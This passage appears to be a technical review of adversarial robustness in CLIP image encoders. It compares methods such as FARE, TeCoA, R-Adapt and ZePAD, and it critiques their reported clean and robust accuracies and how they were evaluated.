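Accuracy and robustness may conflict in any image classifier. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* credits this idea to a 2019 paper by Tsipras and colleagues. Some image features help a classifier on ordinary photos, but an attacker can easily reverse them. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on these features, so it loses the accuracy they provided.

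This probably explains some of the loss, but perhaps not most of it. ΔCLIP, the larger encoder trained on attacked web images from the start, is far more robust than FARE⁴ yet has higher clean accuracy.

That suggests the fine-tuning itself is responsible. The PMG-AFT study found that fine-tuning on attacked images moves an encoder's weights further from the original than ordinary fine-tuning does. ImageNet also covers far fewer subjects than CLIP's original data. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the encoder where the damage occurs by replacing ordinary CLIP's parts with FARE's one after another, starting nearest the input.

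Clean accuracy on flowers, food and car models kept falling as Nie and colleagues replaced the middle and late layers with FARE's. These layers combine simple features into objects, and they conclude that fine-tuning had fitted the layers too closely to ImageNet. Accuracy was lowest near the end, when the encoder was almost entirely FARE. Mixing parts that never trained together could also lower accuracy, but it cannot explain that low point.

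The trade-off was more direct in the early layers, where switching to FARE's weights raised robust accuracy on ImageNet and lowered clean accuracy. On Caltech256, using FARE's weights only in the layer that turns patches of pixels into vectors raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Also using them in the first attention layer raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little.

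In the robust encoders, the first layer acted as a mild blur, which preserves broad shapes and weakens fine patterns. The output of the first attention layer barely varied with the image. For pairs of random photos, its outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.985 in FARE and 0.98 in TeCoA, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

### Whether changing only the early layers is enough

Nie and colleagues built a defence called R-Adapt on these findings. It leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, blurs the image slightly and replaces the output h of the first attention layer with

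$$\hat h=\alpha A+\beta h$$

A is a set of vectors that is the same for every image. In the simplest version, A is ordinary CLIP's response to a plain white image, which requires no training. Another version, R-Adapt⁺, learns A from 2,000 attacked ImageNet photos. Its settings of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 keep only a fifth of the layer's original response. The later layers can still process the image because a transformer adds each attention layer's output to that layer's input.

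The averages over 16 datasets in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* look excellent:

| Encoder | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0% | 57.2% |

The robust accuracies are hard to believe, though. FARE loses only 3.4 points under attack here, while FARE⁴ lost 28.7 points in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues. FARE's accuracy under PGD also barely falls as the attack gets stronger, from 54.5% at 1/255 to 53.7% at 4/255. The choice of datasets is unlikely to explain such a small drop.

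One would expect this pattern if the researchers had computed the attacks on ordinary CLIP and then shown the same images to every encoder. In the *VEAttack* tests, attack images computed on CLIP likewise did almost no harm to LLaVA with FARE. Blurring alone also gave 57.5% robust accuracy on Caltech256, although PGD can easily compute gradients through a blur.

If that is what happened, the replacement experiment shows only that new early layers resist adversarial images made for the old ones, not that they can withstand an attacker who targets them. The clean accuracies do not depend on the attack, so the finding that fine-tuned deep layers do worse on unfamiliar datasets still stands. R-Adapt needs to be tested with PGD run through the blur and the fixed vectors.

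Two other 2026 papers look at the weights as a whole. *Tug-of-War No More* starts from task vectors, the differences between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original ones. Adding a task vector for accuracy to one for robustness gives a model in between, without retraining. With simple addition, accuracy falls at a nearly constant rate as robustness rises. The paper attributes this to simple addition treating all weight changes alike, when some help both goals and others help one but harm the other. If so, a method that keeps the helpful changes and drops the conflicting ones could lose less accuracy.

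*The Geometry of Robustness* instead attributes the trade-off to sharp minima and unstable features. At a sharp minimum, the training loss is low but rises quickly if the weights change slightly. The paper also argues that earlier fine-tuning methods protect at most two of robustness, accuracy on the training data's distribution and accuracy on other data. TeCoA² fits this description because it is somewhat robust and more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet, but much less accurate on other datasets.

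These explanations can all be partly true. Overfitting to ImageNet probably causes much of the loss, since accuracy falls most on some of the datasets least like ImageNet, and large-scale training avoids most of the fall. A direct test would be to train FARE on web images for much longer, with the same encoder and perturbation budget.

### Photos that are difficult without an attack

Standard datasets may understate the cost. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, an audit from April 2026, tested 22 models, including four FARE encoders and two TeCoA encoders, on images that nobody had altered with PGD. There were three kinds:

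- **Misleading text.** One set has 1,000 photos of objects carrying a printed or handwritten label with the wrong name. Another adds wrong class names to ImageNet photos digitally.
- **Naturally difficult photos.** ImageNet-A contains 7,500 real photos that standard ResNet-50 classifiers get wrong and people get right about 90% of the time.
- **Unusual generated scenes.** An image generator drew ten kinds of animal from prompts that a search algorithm had refined to cause mistakes, for example by adding fog or clothes.

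The robust encoders did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, although their ImageNet accuracy was comparable. They scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photos with physical labels. Heatmaps of the image areas that influenced each prediction showed that adversarial training had made the robust encoders' focus smoother, but misleading text still drew it away from the object, which may partly explain their worse results. SigLIP 2 did best overall, which the researchers attribute to its training, possibly because the data was more varied.

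The audit compares groups of models, with three OpenAI encoders in one and six robust encoders in another, so differences in encoder size could account for some of the gap. Schlarmann and colleagues compare encoders of the same size, and their results for drawings are less discouraging. On ImageNet-Sketch, FARE² matches CLIP, and FARE⁴ scores 2.9 points lower. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, CLIP scores 87.9%, FARE² 85.5% and FARE⁴ 80.2%.

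Robust encoders may therefore perform well on images that lack texture but show clear shapes, and poorly on photos that are cluttered or contain misleading words.

### ZePAD and the claim of no clean loss

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) claims to avoid the trade-off altogether. Its method, ZePAD, combines two public encoders, which the defender fine-tunes on attacked images, with a new encoder that the defender trains on clean local data. Each encoder has its own classification layers, which also need labelled data.

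The final prediction is a weighted average of the three. If m is the highest class probability that an encoder gives, its weight is proportional to

$$c=m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

This strongly favours confident encoders. Suppose the clean encoder gives its top class 90% and the other two give theirs 60%. The values of c are then 2.99, 0.81 and 0.81, which gives the clean encoder 65% of the weight. The idea is that the clean encoder should be most confident on ordinary images and the other two on attacked ones.

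Lei and colleagues report that ZePAD raised clean accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, from 65.2% to 94.4%, averaged over 11 public encoders pretrained on ImageNet. But the baseline classifier used only one public encoder, while ZePAD also trained an encoder on SVHN. When the public encoders had already trained on CIFAR-10 and were tested on the same dataset, the average gain was only 0.2 points, and accuracy fell for four of the 11.

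Removing parts of ZePAD shows where the clean accuracy comes from. These results are for one public encoder on a dataset of animal photos:

| Version | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One public encoder, no defence | 85.0% | 35.5% |
| ZePAD without the clean encoder | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| ZePAD without adversarial fine-tuning | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| Full ZePAD | 91.7% | 74.7% |

Without its extra clean encoder, ZePAD is slightly less accurate than a system with no defence, so it makes up for the accuracy lost to robustness by adding a model trained for the task. This can be sensible, but a fair comparison would give the undefended system the same extra encoder.

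Some of the paper's results also contradict the words "zero sacrifice". In a second set of tests, clean accuracy fell on three of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, it fell for all ten pairs of encoders, by an average of 1.9 points and at most 6.3.

Those tests are called white-box in the paper, but the attacker had only the two public encoders, not the clean one. An attacker with full access could run PGD through all three encoders and the weighted average. The main attack, AdvEncoder, also requires no knowledge of the task, so the robust accuracies are weak evidence of how well the system would withstand an attack aimed at all of it.

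The extra encoders raised running time by about a third and more than doubled memory use, from 67 to 157 megabytes. The public encoders in that test were small ResNet-18 networks, and using three ViT-L/14 encoders instead of one would add far more time and memory.

Lei and colleagues also tried CLIP in the fine-tuned part of ZePAD. Clean accuracy on STL-10 rose from 82.4% to 96.8%, but the baseline again used smaller encoders without CLIP. The original ViT-L/14 scores 99.3% on STL-10 without training on it, so this result does not show that ZePAD preserves CLIP's accuracy. ZePAD's classification layers also fix the list of classes in advance, so it loses the zero-shot classification that fine-tuned encoders such as FARE retain.
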